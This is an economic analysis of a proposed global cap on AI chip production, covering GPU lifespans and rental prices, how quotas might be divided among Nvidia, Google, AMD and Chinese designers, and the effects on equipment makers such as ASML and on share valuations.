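*How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) collects evidence that points to a lifespan of seven to nine years for AI chips. Investors who think cloud companies overstate their profits often put it at about three. Google's cloud retired its last P100 chips in September 2026 after about nine years, and Microsoft's retired the V100 after about eight. At one American supercomputing center, operators replaced about 0.4 percent of their A100s and 0.8 percent of their H100s per year. The H100 figure is based on only 146 days of use, so it is weak evidence of how those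 chips will age.

An often repeated failure rate of 9 percent a year comes from Meta's training of Llama 3. Zeoli points out that Meta was counting interruptions to the training run, and that a restart fixes most memory errors.

Huang also puts a chip's life at eight years or more, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *A GPU már nem amortizálódik, hanem felértékelődik* (2026), though Nvidia has an interest in buyers believing this. Contracts are better evidence, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has signed one for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after those chips came out, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

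Large cloud companies typically spread the cost of a chip evenly over about six years in their accounts (straight-line depreciation). CoreWeave's lenders also use six years and assume the chips are worth nothing afterwards, according to *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). But a chip that a company has fully written off can still compete with new ones.

Longer chip lives would also tighten the cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues, because fewer chips would need replacing at first. In the earlier example, where chips lasted five years, first-year replacements equaled about 6 percent of the last uncapped year's output. If chips lasted eight years, first-year replacements would equal less than 1 percent.

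### Do old chips really compete with new ones?

The example treats all chips as interchangeable, which implies that their rents move together, but in practice they only partly do. While the newest chips' median rent more than doubled between October 2024 and November 2026, Sarı found that the oldest group's fell from $1.77 an hour to $1.06. Chips that old seem to take little business from new ones, so fewer of the chips in use compete with new ones than the example assumes, and a cap would raise prices more than it suggests.

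The H100 is a closer competitor. It rented for more than $8 an hour in mid-2023, according to Zeoli, and one-year contracts had fallen to $1.70 an hour by October 2025. TrendForce reported that as prices fell, small cloud companies undercut the hyperscalers, which left their list prices mostly unchanged. Then new chips ran short and buyers went back to the H100. By March 2026 a one-year contract cost $2.35 an hour. SemiAnalysis found some customers renewing two- or three-year-old H100 contracts at the original price, and others signing up for four more years.

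SemiAnalysis writes that the newest systems are best for running large models, but older H100s can still be the best value for training. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also keep older Nvidia chips useful. These models make many tasks cheap to do on rented hardware, and a cap that raised the price of leading models would presumably shift more work to open-weight ones.

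Existing chips can also return to the market. In November 2026 Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s owned by SpaceX. Parekh reported that SpaceX offered them to other tenants at about $5 an hour, 23 percent below the market rate. Around the same time, new American rules barred Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which left the data centers' operators looking for other customers.

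Rents for Nvidia's B300 fell 24 percent from their October peak, according to Parekh. But InternetUA's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, cites index providers who saw only a brief dip. By one index, the B200 rented for $8.92 an hour in early December, up from $6.38 three months earlier. Both accounts can be true if rents fell from a peak but stayed above their summer level.

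Few of these chips are resold. Owners seldom move a rack once it has power and cooling, and loan agreements at CoreWeave and two similar companies forbid selling the servers, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The lack of resale doesn't protect Nvidia much, because a customer who can rent an old chip has less need to buy a new one. Even without a rental market, the hyperscalers can keep their own chips longer.

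### What if buyers expect scarcity to last?

So far, chip prices have followed current rents. But a buyer pays for everything a chip will earn over its life, and under a lasting cap, chips would be scarcer in later years than in the first.

Suppose an industry makes 5 chips a year and each lasts eight years, so 40 are in use. Demand is constant, with an elasticity of 0.5. A cap then permanently halves output. In the first year the installed base shrinks by only 2.5 chips, but by the eighth year it has shrunk by half.

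| Year of the cap | Chips in use | Change in rents | Change in revenue if prices follow current rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5 | +14% | −43% |
| 3 | 32.5 | +51% | −24% |
| 5 | 27.5 | +112% | +6% |
| 8 | 20 | +300% | +100% |

A chip bought in the first year earns rent for all eight years, at an average of 2.2 times what it would have earned without the cap. Buyers who foresee this should be willing to pay 2.2 times the old price, and the manufacturers' first-year revenue then rises by 10 percent instead of falling by 43 percent. If buyers discount later income by 10 percent a year, the price only doubles and first-year revenue stays about the same.

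Zeoli gives the example of an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network. After running costs, it earned $32,500 in its first year and $14,700 in its third, and he expects it to earn about $101,000 over six years. If it had kept earning as much as in its first year, the total would be $195,000. A cap that stopped rents from falling would therefore make a new chip much more valuable, though 2023 was an unusually good year for owners.

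Owners already seem to expect their chips to hold their value. HardverFokusz.hu, citing the data company Silicon Data, reports that a B200 resells for 158 percent of its original price. Because so many owners are unable to sell, this price may reflect only a few deals.

Buyers would pay extra in anticipation of scarcity only if they trusted the cap to last. Under the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, governments could raise the quotas at any time. A company that had paid double for a chip would then lose money, so buyers would probably offer less. Demand could also shrink, particularly under an agreement that restricted training.

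### The Coase conjecture

Even without a cap, a chip seller might like to promise customers that chips will stay scarce. In 1972 the economist Ronald Coase explained why such a promise is hard to believe.

Suppose a monopolist can make a chip for 20. One customer would pay 100 for it and another would pay 50. The monopolist would earn the most, 80, by selling one chip for 100 and never making another. But once it has sold the first chip, it can earn another 30 by selling a second for 50. The first customer expects this and waits. Both end up paying 50, and the monopolist earns only 60.

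If the monopolist has many customers and cuts its price often, the price keeps falling toward 20, and patient customers wait for the lower price. Coase conjectured that the monopolist would then have to charge close to cost from the start, even without rivals, because it competes with its own future output.

An enforced cap solves this problem for the seller. If the law forbids making a second chip, the first customer has no reason to wait and pays 100.

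Nvidia is far from the extreme case, since it earns a gross margin of about 75 percent. Waiting is expensive for its customers. The buyer in Zeoli's example would have given up $32,500 in the first year to save part of a $40,000 purchase. Demand has also grown quickly, and full factories have kept Nvidia from flooding the market. The commitment a cap provides would be worth more to Nvidia if supply caught up with demand, as some investors feared in November.

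Nvidia's lenders and partners would also benefit from future scarcity. According to SiliconANGLE, a financing plan announced in August, with a headline figure of $500 billion, would fund data centers partly on the basis of what the chips are expected to be worth later. Each new chip Nvidia sells makes that resale value a little less certain.

### What happens if customers stop upgrading?

Nvidia can also limit competition from its old chips by bringing out much better ones. The Decoder reported that by January 2026 the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the H100, its main product two years earlier, brought in less than 10 percent.

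Most of the new chips were additions rather than replacements for older ones. The clusters tracked in Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) contain 460,904 chips of the H100's generation and 41,208 of the older A100s. The data centers had bought far more of the later generation than a one-for-one swap would require.

If a cap allowed only replacements, Nvidia would lose the sales that come from expansion. In 2025, there were 20 new chips for every 30 in use at the end of the year. Keeping 30 in use requires only 3.75 new chips a year if each lasts eight years and their ages are evenly spread. Designers would have to charge more than five times as much per chip to earn the same revenue.

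Owners would also replace chips more slowly. They usually retire chips that still work, either because newer chips have pushed rents down toward the cost of running the old ones or because they need the electricity for something better. A six-year-old A100 rents for at least $1.02 an hour and costs about $0.40 to run, according to Zeoli. Under a cap, its rent would probably rise and fewer new chips would compete for its power supply, so its owner would have little reason to retire it.

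A cap on the number of chips would at least let Nvidia charge more for each new generation, but under a cap on total performance, a faster chip uses up more of the allowance. A new generation would then have to sell mainly on lower running costs, and replacing an A100 with newer hardware of equal computing power could save its owner at most about $0.40 an hour.

The research limits in the draft by Scher and colleagues would go further. If Nvidia couldn't improve its chips, customers would no longer wait to buy the next generation, but they would also have little reason to replace a chip before it broke. Nvidia could still profit from the scarcity of old chips if it rented them out instead of selling them. But it has already sold most of the chips it has made, so the income from those would go to the customers who own them.

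## How would a quota be divided among chip designers?

If a cap limited finished chips, each designer would keep the extra profit on its own quota, so designers would care as much about how output was divided as about the cap itself. Any rule for dividing it would have to start from current shares, which depend heavily on what one counts.

### Who sells how much

Nvidia supplied 65.5 percent of the computing power that the five largest designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google supplied about 22 percent, AMD and Amazon about 5 percent each, and Huawei 3 percent.

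These shares are in H100 equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, this measure divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI, by that of an H100. The shares would differ if they were based on the number of chips or on money. The table uses estimates from Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* for the third quarter of 2024, just before Nvidia's Blackwell generation began shipping. It leaves out Amazon, whose estimates Epoch AI later cut.

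| Designer | Share of chips | Share of computing power | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 57% | 68% | 81% |
| Google | 30% | 15% | 7% |
| AMD | 8% | 14% | 5% |
| Huawei | 6% | 4% | 6% |

Google's share of spending is small partly because it uses its own chips, called TPUs, and the figure counts only what it pays Broadcom, the American company that handles the TPU's physical design and orders it from TSMC. The 86 percent share given earlier for Nvidia is probably also a share of revenue. If so, the elasticity estimate from Nvidia's margin was too high. Using Nvidia's market share of about 66 percent instead lowers the maximum market-wide elasticity from 1.15 to 0.9.

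Designers rarely publish how many chips they sell. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides revenue from AI chips by estimated prices. For Google, it divides the company's estimated payments to Broadcom by a price calculated from production costs and Broadcom's margin. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' estimates. Most of the results could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, though the Nvidia figures are fairly close to those disclosed by its CEO, Jensen Huang.

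Other designers probably account for less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, but some are growing. Meta had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips by March 2026, most of them far slower than an H100. By September, Broadcom was increasing shipments of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

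### Past sales, equal shares or contracted capacity

Suppose Nvidia sold 70 chips last year, the owner of a fast-growing custom chip sold 10, and three other designers sold 20 between them. For next year, Nvidia has contracted foundry capacity for 120 chips, the custom chip's owner for 40, the other three for 30, and a new designer with no sales for 10. The contracts total 200 chips, but a cap allows only 100.

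| Designer | Planned output | Quota from past sales | Quota from equal shares | Quota from contracted capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 120 | 70 | 16.7 | 60 |
| Fast-growing custom chip | 40 | 10 | 16.7 | 20 |
| New designer | 10 | 0 | 16.7 | 5 |
| Three others together | 30 | 20 | 50 | 15 |

Dividing the quota by past sales suits Nvidia best. Nvidia gives up 42 percent of its planned output, while the custom chip's owner gives up 75 percent and the new designer can't sell anything. A company that expects to grow faster than the market will oppose this basis because it freezes the company's share.

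The Beijing chip designer Cambricon is an extreme case. It sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025 and reportedly aims for 500,000 AI chips in 2026. A quota equal to its 2025 sales would allow less than a quarter of its 2026 target.

The choice of base period could matter as much as the choice of rule. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, he reports that the computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If that pace continued through 2026, TPUs made up roughly 14 percent of the computing power sold in the second quarter and 22 percent in the third, so Google would have good reason to argue for the third quarter as the base period.

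Governments would also have to agree on what each company had sold. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon published a figure. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 chips, a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate. Inspectors could check company records, but companies would have a reason to overstate their past sales if quotas were based on them. Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, which would count toward a quota based on production but not one based on sales.

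Dividing the quota equally would give a new designer more than it planned to use. If it could sell the unused quota, Nvidia would be the obvious buyer, and the newcomer would collect scarcity rent on chips it never designed. Investors could then set up design companies just to claim quotas, and Nvidia might split itself into several companies for the same reason. Each new company would shrink everyone else's share.

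Dividing the quota by contracted capacity cuts every designer's planned output in half in this example. It still lets output of the custom chip grow and gives the newcomer a start, so growing companies would find it the easiest of the three rules to accept. It also favors companies rich enough to reserve capacity years ahead. If designers learned of the rule in advance, they would book more capacity than they needed, so governments would have to use contracts signed before the announcement.

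Regulators would also have to decide who gets the quota for chips that one company orders or helps design for another. Broadcom places Google's orders with TSMC, and Amazon works with the design firms Marvell and Alchip. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, for a separate dataset on chip components, assigns this capacity to Google and Amazon because the chips are built for them. Regulators could do the same, but Broadcom might object. A designer's share of wafers can also differ from its share of packaging or memory, because chips use them in different proportions.

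None of the three rules is stable in a market that changes this fast. Governments could combine them, for example by dividing most of the cap according to contracts, reserving 5 percent for newcomers and revising the shares each year. But annual revisions would give companies a reason to lobby every year and to overbook capacity to try to win a larger quota.

### Why a small producer can ask for more

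In the standard theory of bargaining, which goes back to the mathematician John Nash, a cartel member's share depends on what it would earn without an agreement. This often favors smaller members.

In the earlier example, the price is 100 minus the number of chips sold, and each chip costs 20 to make. Suppose a large firm makes 50 chips and a small one makes 10, the most it can. The price is 40, so the large firm earns 1,000 and the small one earns 200. If both cut output by a fifth, the price rises to 52 and they earn 1,280 and 256.

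The small firm can do better by refusing. If only the large firm cuts its output, the price still rises to 50, and the small firm earns 300 on its 10 chips while the large firm earns 1,200. The large firm could instead offer the small firm a quota for its full 10 chips and reduce its own output to 38. The small firm would then earn 320 and the large firm 1,216, so both would be better off than if the small firm stayed out. The small firm's share of output would rise from 17 to 21 percent.

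In the 1980s the economists Martin Osborne and Carolyn Pitchik modeled two colluding firms of different sizes and found a similar pattern, in which the smaller firm earned more per unit of capacity.

A binding cap would weaken this bargaining position for companies, because they could not legally refuse their quotas. AMD, for example, could lobby for a bigger share but could not keep producing outside the agreement. A government could still keep its country's chip production outside the agreement by declining to sign, which matters most for China.

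### Chips or computing power?

A cap on the number of chips rewards designers for making each chip faster. Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their total computing power doubled because Google had moved to more powerful chips. If a cap had frozen the number of TPUs, the newer mix would still have provided about 21 percent more computing power.

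Regulators would first have to decide what counts as one chip. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator contains two large pieces of silicon in one package. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's CEO, counted each piece separately when he announced sales of 6 million Blackwell GPUs, which Epoch AI counts as 3 million. If the law counted packages, designers would try to fit more silicon into each one.

A cap on total computing power would remove this reward. A designer would then want to earn as much as possible per unit of performance. The next table shows how much this changes the ranking of chips. It uses Epoch AI's approximate prices and performance figures for chips sold in 2024 and 2025.

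| Chip | Price per chip | H100 equivalents per chip | Price per H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 1 | $25,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | $12,000 | 0.15 | $80,000 |
| AMD MI300X | $12,500 | 1.32 | $9,500 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | $20,000 | 0.77 | $25,900 |
| Google TPU v7 | $12,000 | 2.3 | $5,200 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $5,900 |

A cap on total performance, rather than on the number of chips, can make a slow chip more profitable than a fast one. With a quota of 1,000 chips, Nvidia could sell $25 million of H100s or $12 million of H20s, a much slower chip it made for China to comply with American export rules. With a quota of 1,000 H100 equivalents, it could sell the same $25 million of H100s or about 6,700 H20s for $80 million. The H20's buyers had few alternatives, however, so Nvidia could not have sold that many worldwide at the same price.

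The ranking is less useful for Google and Amazon because the prices for their chips are what they pay suppliers, while they earn their profit from the cloud and AI services that run on the chips.

A performance cap also needs a measure of performance, and designers would improve whatever the measure left out. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew by a factor of only 2.6. A cap on 8-bit operations would have missed much of the growth in agent capacity. Under such a cap, a designer could add memory or faster connections between chips, which would help it charge more without using more of its quota.

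### Buyers that design their own chips

The hyperscalers' interests are mixed. They would earn higher rents on the chips they already own, but they would have fewer new chips to rent out and would grow more slowly. A company that uses its chips mainly for its own products, as Meta does, would pay more to expand without collecting higher rents.

A hyperscaler with its own chip design can avoid part of the price increase. A TPU v7 costs about $5,000 to make, and Google pays Broadcom roughly $12,000 for it. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75 percent, the same chip would cost Google around $20,000. Amazon, which owns the design firm Annapurna Labs, leaves its outside partners much less profit than Google leaves Broadcom.

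A quota for custom chips would be especially valuable because each chip Google is allowed to make is one it doesn't have to buy from Nvidia at the higher price under the cap. Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, mostly in TPUs, while the other hyperscalers rely mainly on Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Dividing the quota by past sales would therefore give Google a substantial share and Microsoft little, so Microsoft would probably support reserving part of the quota for newcomers.

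Google might still prefer a rule based on contracts. *Уже через два года Google может обойти Nvidia по количеству проданных ИИ-чипов* (MPAK, 2026) reported a forecast that Google could sell more AI chips than Nvidia by 2028. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said in September that his company could ship "significantly more" than its forecast implied (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). The forecast was lower partly because of doubt about whether customers' data centers would be ready.

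Custom chips also give buyers leverage over Nvidia. SemiAnalysis estimated that OpenAI had saved about 30 percent on its Nvidia chips before deploying any TPUs, because it could threaten to switch to them. Quotas would make that threat much weaker. If Google had already committed its whole TPU quota, OpenAI could switch only by outbidding another customer, so Nvidia would have less reason to offer discounts.

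### What share would China accept?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei and Cambricon together sold about 560,000 H100 equivalents in 2025, roughly 5 percent of the world total. They aim to sell far more, and analysts expect Chinese designers to supply 90 percent of their home market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

China accounted for 19 percent of Nvidia's data center sales in 2023, before tighter export rules, and about 13 percent in 2024. If China buys 15 percent of the world's AI computing power, Chinese designers would need a global share of 13 or 14 percent to supply 90 percent of its purchases. A quota based on 2025 sales would give them well under half of that share. Beijing would be unlikely to accept such a quota, because China would have to import chips or go without them.

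The other rules also have problems for China. The Chinese foundry SMIC makes Cambricon's chips, so a rule that counted only contracts with TSMC would give Cambricon no quota. A cap on chip numbers would reward faster designs, but American export controls restrict Huawei's access to the technology needed to manufacture them. China would therefore probably prefer a cap on computing power, with a share based on its plans.

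The United States could offer China a quota that rises over several years. As long as Chinese factories couldn't make enough chips to fill it, the unused part would cost other producers little, unless China could sell it to them. But a generous quota would allow the kind of build-up that the draft by Scher and colleagues is meant to prevent.

If China stayed outside the cap, it would be like the small firm in the example. Its designers could keep expanding while the cap raised prices elsewhere.

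### The 75,000-chip limit

An American export plan shows how designers would compete under a shared limit. In March 2026, US officials were considering a limit of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese buyer, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). AMD's MI325, a chip with similar capabilities, would have counted toward the same limit, so each MI325 a company bought would have reduced the number of H200s it could buy by one.

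A buyer with such a limit picks the chip whose value to it most exceeds the price. Suppose an H200 is worth $50,000 to a Chinese company and costs $30,000, for a gain of $20,000. If an MI325 is worth $40,000 to the same company, AMD has to charge less than $20,000 to win the order. Because Nvidia and AMD compete to fill the same limit, the buyer keeps part of the scarcity rent. If each designer had its own quota, AMD could charge more, since buyers could buy its chips in addition to Nvidia's.

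The limit seems to have ended up higher. By August, each company's American license was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). It is unclear whether AMD's chips still count toward the same total. In November, ServerNews reported, citing Bloomberg, that the United States had approved sales of several hundred thousand Nvidia and AMD accelerators to Chinese customers (*Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba*, 2026).

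Few of those chips had reached China by the summer. In July the American official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the number was very small (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing was also restricting imports, and that month it was considering letting companies buy 200,000 H200s, less than half of what they had requested (Zafar, 2026, *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. China's import limit mattered more to Nvidia than the American export limit, and it left Huawei and Cambricon with more of their home market.

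## Who loses when chip output stops growing?

A cap might let AI chip producers charge more, but the companies that sell them chipmaking machines would not be able to raise prices, because a limit on chips doesn't make the machines scarce. These companies would also sell fewer machines, and their sales could collapse even if chip output held steady.

Suppose chipmakers own 100 machines. Every year they buy 20 more to expand and 5 to replace worn-out ones, so equipment makers sell 25. If a cap stops the growth, they sell only the 5 replacements, 80 percent less, while chipmakers produce exactly as much as before. When growth stops completely:

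fall in equipment sales = growth rate ÷ (growth rate + replacement rate)

A cap that allowed output to grow by 5 percent a year would still reduce equipment sales by 60 percent. A cap that pushed output below its current level would reduce sales more than a freeze would, because chipmakers could use their idle machines as replacements. If a quarter of the machines were idle, chipmakers could buy none for five years.

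### ASML and the other equipment makers

If AI chip output were capped, the rest of the chip industry could still grow, for example by selling more chips to phone makers. AI chips took only about 12 percent of advanced processor production in 2025, but AI accounts for a much larger share of the industry's growth.

Suppose plants for advanced processors have 100 machines, 12 of which make AI chips. AI capacity grows 60 percent a year, about as fast as JPMorgan expected AI chip shipments to grow in 2026, and other capacity grows 5 percent. Chipmakers would buy about 7 machines that year to expand AI output, 4 to expand other output and 5 as replacements. Freezing AI output would reduce machine purchases by 43 percent. If AI chips took 20 percent of production, as they may by now, the reduction would be 57 percent.

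ASML, the only maker of EUV scanners, expects sales of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026, as Nordqvist (2026) reported in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*. Some of this comes from servicing and upgrading machines that customers already own, which brought in €5.2 billion in the first half of the year, according to ASML's *Statutory Interim Report 2026* (2026), and €3.3 billion in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter is similar, service and upgrade sales will reach about €12 billion for the year.

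The table estimates what ASML would earn if sales of new machines fell by 43 or 80 percent. It assumes a gross margin of 56 percent and keeps research, sales and administration costs at €1.6 billion a quarter, the level that ASML (2026) forecast in July.

| € billion a year | 2026 forecast | Machine sales fall 43% | Machine sales fall 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| New machines | 32.5 | 18.5 | 6.5 |
| Service and upgrades | 12 | 12 | 12 |
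| Total sales | 44.5 | 30.5 | 18.5 |
| Operating profit | 18.5 | 10.7 | 4.0 |

ASML would stay profitable in both cases, but it would lose 42 percent of its operating profit in the milder one and 78 percent in the other. These estimates assume that sales of all its machines fall by the same percentage. In the second quarter, 51 percent of machine sales went to makers of processors and other logic chips and 49 percent to memory makers. ASML expected machine sales to memory makers to rise by more than 75 percent this year, compared with 25 percent for advanced logic, because shortages of HBM and ordinary memory had led memory makers to build new plants. Under a cap, they could convert HBM lines to ordinary memory instead of building new ones, so their orders might fall further than those of processor makers.

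Part of the €12 billion would disappear too. Chipmakers that are short of capacity pay ASML for upgrades that let a scanner process more wafers. Demand for these upgrades has been so strong that ASML has raised its forecast for 2026 growth in service and upgrade sales from just over 30 percent in July to about 50 percent, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026). A chipmaker that is not allowed to raise its output has little use for such upgrades. If service and upgrade sales fell back to their 2025 level, they would total about €8 billion.

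Other parts of ASML's business are safer. About a fifth of its sales come from China, where growth is mainly in less advanced chips that a cap would not cover. Chipmakers also buy scanners to move to new generations of processors, which designers would want even more under a cap on the number of chips. A cap on total performance would weaken that demand, and the research limits in the draft by Scher and colleagues could end much of it.

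The later a cap came, the more of ASML's factory space it would leave empty. ASML plans to raise its capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and is considering at least another 30 percent in 2028, after which it could build about 69 percent more scanners a year than it does now. Its sales would hold up for a while if customers didn't cancel, because by July it had almost sold out its standard EUV scanners for 2027 and had taken many orders for 2028.

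Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make machines that deposit and etch the layers of a chip, and KLA makes machines that inspect them. Chipmakers buy this equipment for the same new plants, so the same arithmetic applies. How much each company would lose depends on its customers. One that sells mostly to HBM makers would lose a lot, while one that sells to plants for car and industrial chips would lose very little. All four also earn money from service and spare parts.

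Suppliers of packaging equipment would do worst, because AI chips use about 90 percent of advanced packaging capacity. If that capacity grows by 60 percent a year and chipmakers replace 5 percent of it, a freeze would cut orders by 92 percent. TSMC told investors in July that it would spend 10 to 20 percent of its 2026 capital budget, or roughly $6 billion to $13 billion, on packaging, testing, mask making and similar items.

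Governments could reverse ASML's position by capping scanners instead of chips. ASML would then sell the scarce input and could charge far more for each machine. Neither of the two cap proposals limits scanners.

Materials suppliers depend much less on growth. Chipmakers use up silicon wafers, gases and chemicals as they produce, so suppliers' sales follow the number of wafers processed. If AI output stopped growing, a wafer supplier would keep its current sales. If AI output fell by a quarter and AI chips used 12 percent of wafers, the supplier would lose 3 percent of its sales. Only companies that specialize in materials for HBM or advanced packaging would lose nearly a quarter of their sales.

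### Why share prices depend on growth

Shareholders in the chip producers themselves could also lose, even if a cap raised this year's profit. A share is a claim on all of a company's future profit, and investors value later profit less than profit today. At a discount rate of 10 percent, they treat $110 next year as worth $100 now. If profit grows at a steady rate forever, the company is worth:

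value = next year's profit ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

A company that will earn 100 next year and grow by 6 percent a year is therefore worth 100 ÷ 0.04, or 2,500. If a cap raises its profit to 150 but ends the growth, the company is worth 150 ÷ 0.10, or 1,500. Although its profit is 50 percent higher, its owners' shares are worth 40 percent less. The cap would have to raise profit to 250 to leave them no worse off.

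This comparison assumes that growth costs nothing. A company usually has to spend part of its profit to grow, and a capped company could pay that money to shareholders instead. If the company in the example spends 40 of every 100 in profit on expansion, its owners receive 60, growing by 6 percent, which is worth 1,500. A flat profit of 150 would be worth the same to them.

The next table extends the example to other growth rates, again at a discount rate of 10 percent.

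| Growth without a cap | Flat profit needed if growth is free | Flat profit needed if expansion takes 40% of profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 125 | 75 |
| 4% | 167 | 100 |
| 6% | 250 | 150 |
| 8% | 500 | 300 |

The company in the top row spends a lot on expansion but grows little. If expansion takes 40 percent of its profit, a cap could cut that profit by a quarter without leaving its owners worse off. Owners of a fast-growing company with low expansion costs would need an enormous increase in profit to make up for the lost growth.

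At a 10 percent discount rate, a company whose profit never changed would be worth 40 times its latest quarterly profit. Investors who pay more are counting on growth or accepting a lower return. Nvidia reported earning $2.70 a share in the October quarter, so without growth a share would be worth $108. TSMC earned NT$29.43 a share in the third quarter, according to 张, so without growth a share would be worth about NT$1,180.

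The same rule gives roughly €515 a share for ASML. *ASML gains after Q2 beat, raises 2026 outlook on AI chip demand* reports that BofA Securities had a target price of €2,022 in July. An investor who agreed with BofA would need ASML's profit to quadruple to make up for the lost growth, but a cap would reduce it.

Nvidia forecasts 75 percent revenue growth next year. If profit rose by the same percentage and then never grew again, a share would be worth $189, compared with $108 if profit stayed at its current level.

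Memory makers are different because their profits have risen so fast that investors may expect them to fall. An annual profit of 100 that shrinks by 10 percent a year is worth 500 at a 10 percent discount rate. If a cap reduced the profit to 60 but kept it there, the company would be worth 600. Shareholders who think today's memory prices are temporary could therefore gain from a cap that made even part of the profit last.

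### What producers would save by not expanding

TSMC could save the most by not expanding. In the second and third quarters of 2026, its operations brought in NT$1,703 billion in cash, and it spent NT$939 billion of that, or 55 percent, on plants and equipment, which left NT$764 billion. If a quarter of the spending replaced old equipment and the rest paid for expansion, TSMC would have had about NT$1,470 billion left without expanding, nearly twice as much.

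At a 10 percent discount rate, doubling the cash available to shareholders makes up for lost growth of about 5 percent a year. TSMC expects its revenue to grow by about 44 percent in 2026 alone. A freeze would therefore benefit its shareholders only if the boom were about to end, or if the cap also let TSMC raise its prices a great deal. (The example freezes the whole company. A cap on AI wafers would save less and cost less, because TSMC would keep expanding for other customers.)

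Nvidia would save much less on construction because it owns no chip plants. Its suppliers fund most of the expansion, and Nvidia pays them through the price of each chip. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the October quarter, 43 percent of its net income. It could probably return more under a cap because it would have less reason to stockpile parts or finance its customers' data centers. But its shareholders would mostly be giving up growth that had cost them little.

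### Spending that companies have already promised

A producer can't save money that it has already spent or promised. TSMC's 2026 budget for plants and equipment is $60 billion to $64 billion, and the average forecast for 2027 among analysts surveyed by Bloomberg is $75 billion. TSMC has nearly 20 plants under construction. Over the next several years, it plans 13 plants for advanced processors and packaging in Taiwan and another five or six abroad.

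TSMC could still postpone much of this. In July it raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion to $265 billion, but chairman C.C. Wei told an analyst that the schedule would depend on the market. TSMC could also use many of the machines for other products. It is already converting equipment from its 5-nanometer process to the newer 3-nanometer one and moving work between process generations as demand changes.

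It is less certain that enough other customers would want the capacity, because expensive components are already hurting consumer products. If a cap made ordinary memory cheaper, phone makers might sell more phones and order more processors, which would use some of the capacity. New packaging plants would be harder to fill.

Nvidia's supply commitments are larger. They reached $390 billion in the October quarter, as secwatch.observer reported, and Nvidia spent about $29 billion that quarter producing what it sold. At that rate, the commitments would cover more than three years of production. If Nvidia had to take delivery over two years while a cap held its production costs at the October level, it would use about $233 billion worth. It would be left with roughly $157 billion in parts and capacity that it couldn't turn into chips, equal to about two quarters of its current operating profit.

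Nvidia might not bear all of this loss. A cap on the number of chips would let it use some of the surplus in larger and more complex products, and a law that forbade production might release it from its contracts. In that case, the loss would fall on TSMC and the memory makers, which have been building plants to fill Nvidia's orders.

Nvidia has already had a small loss of this kind. In 2025 the United States began requiring a license to export the H20, the slower chip that Nvidia made for China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and for supplies it had agreed to buy (Game Industry Library, 2025). The export rule affected one product with one main market, whereas a global cap would cover everything Nvidia sells for AI. Governments could reduce the damage by announcing a cap a few years ahead, but companies might then rush to make as many chips as possible before it began.

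### How have investors reacted to news about growth?

No government has announced a cap on AI chips, so share prices offer only indirect evidence of how investors would respond to one, but they do show how much investors care about future growth. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong AI model that it said it had trained cheaply, and investors began to doubt that AI would need so many chips. Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent in one day, although its current profit had not changed. Its quarterly revenue has more than tripled since autumn 2024.

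The fall in Nvidia's shares is only partial evidence of how a cap would affect them. Investors feared weaker demand, which would have reduced both the number of chips sold and their price. A cap would reduce the number sold but raise the price, so the shares might fall less, or even rise.

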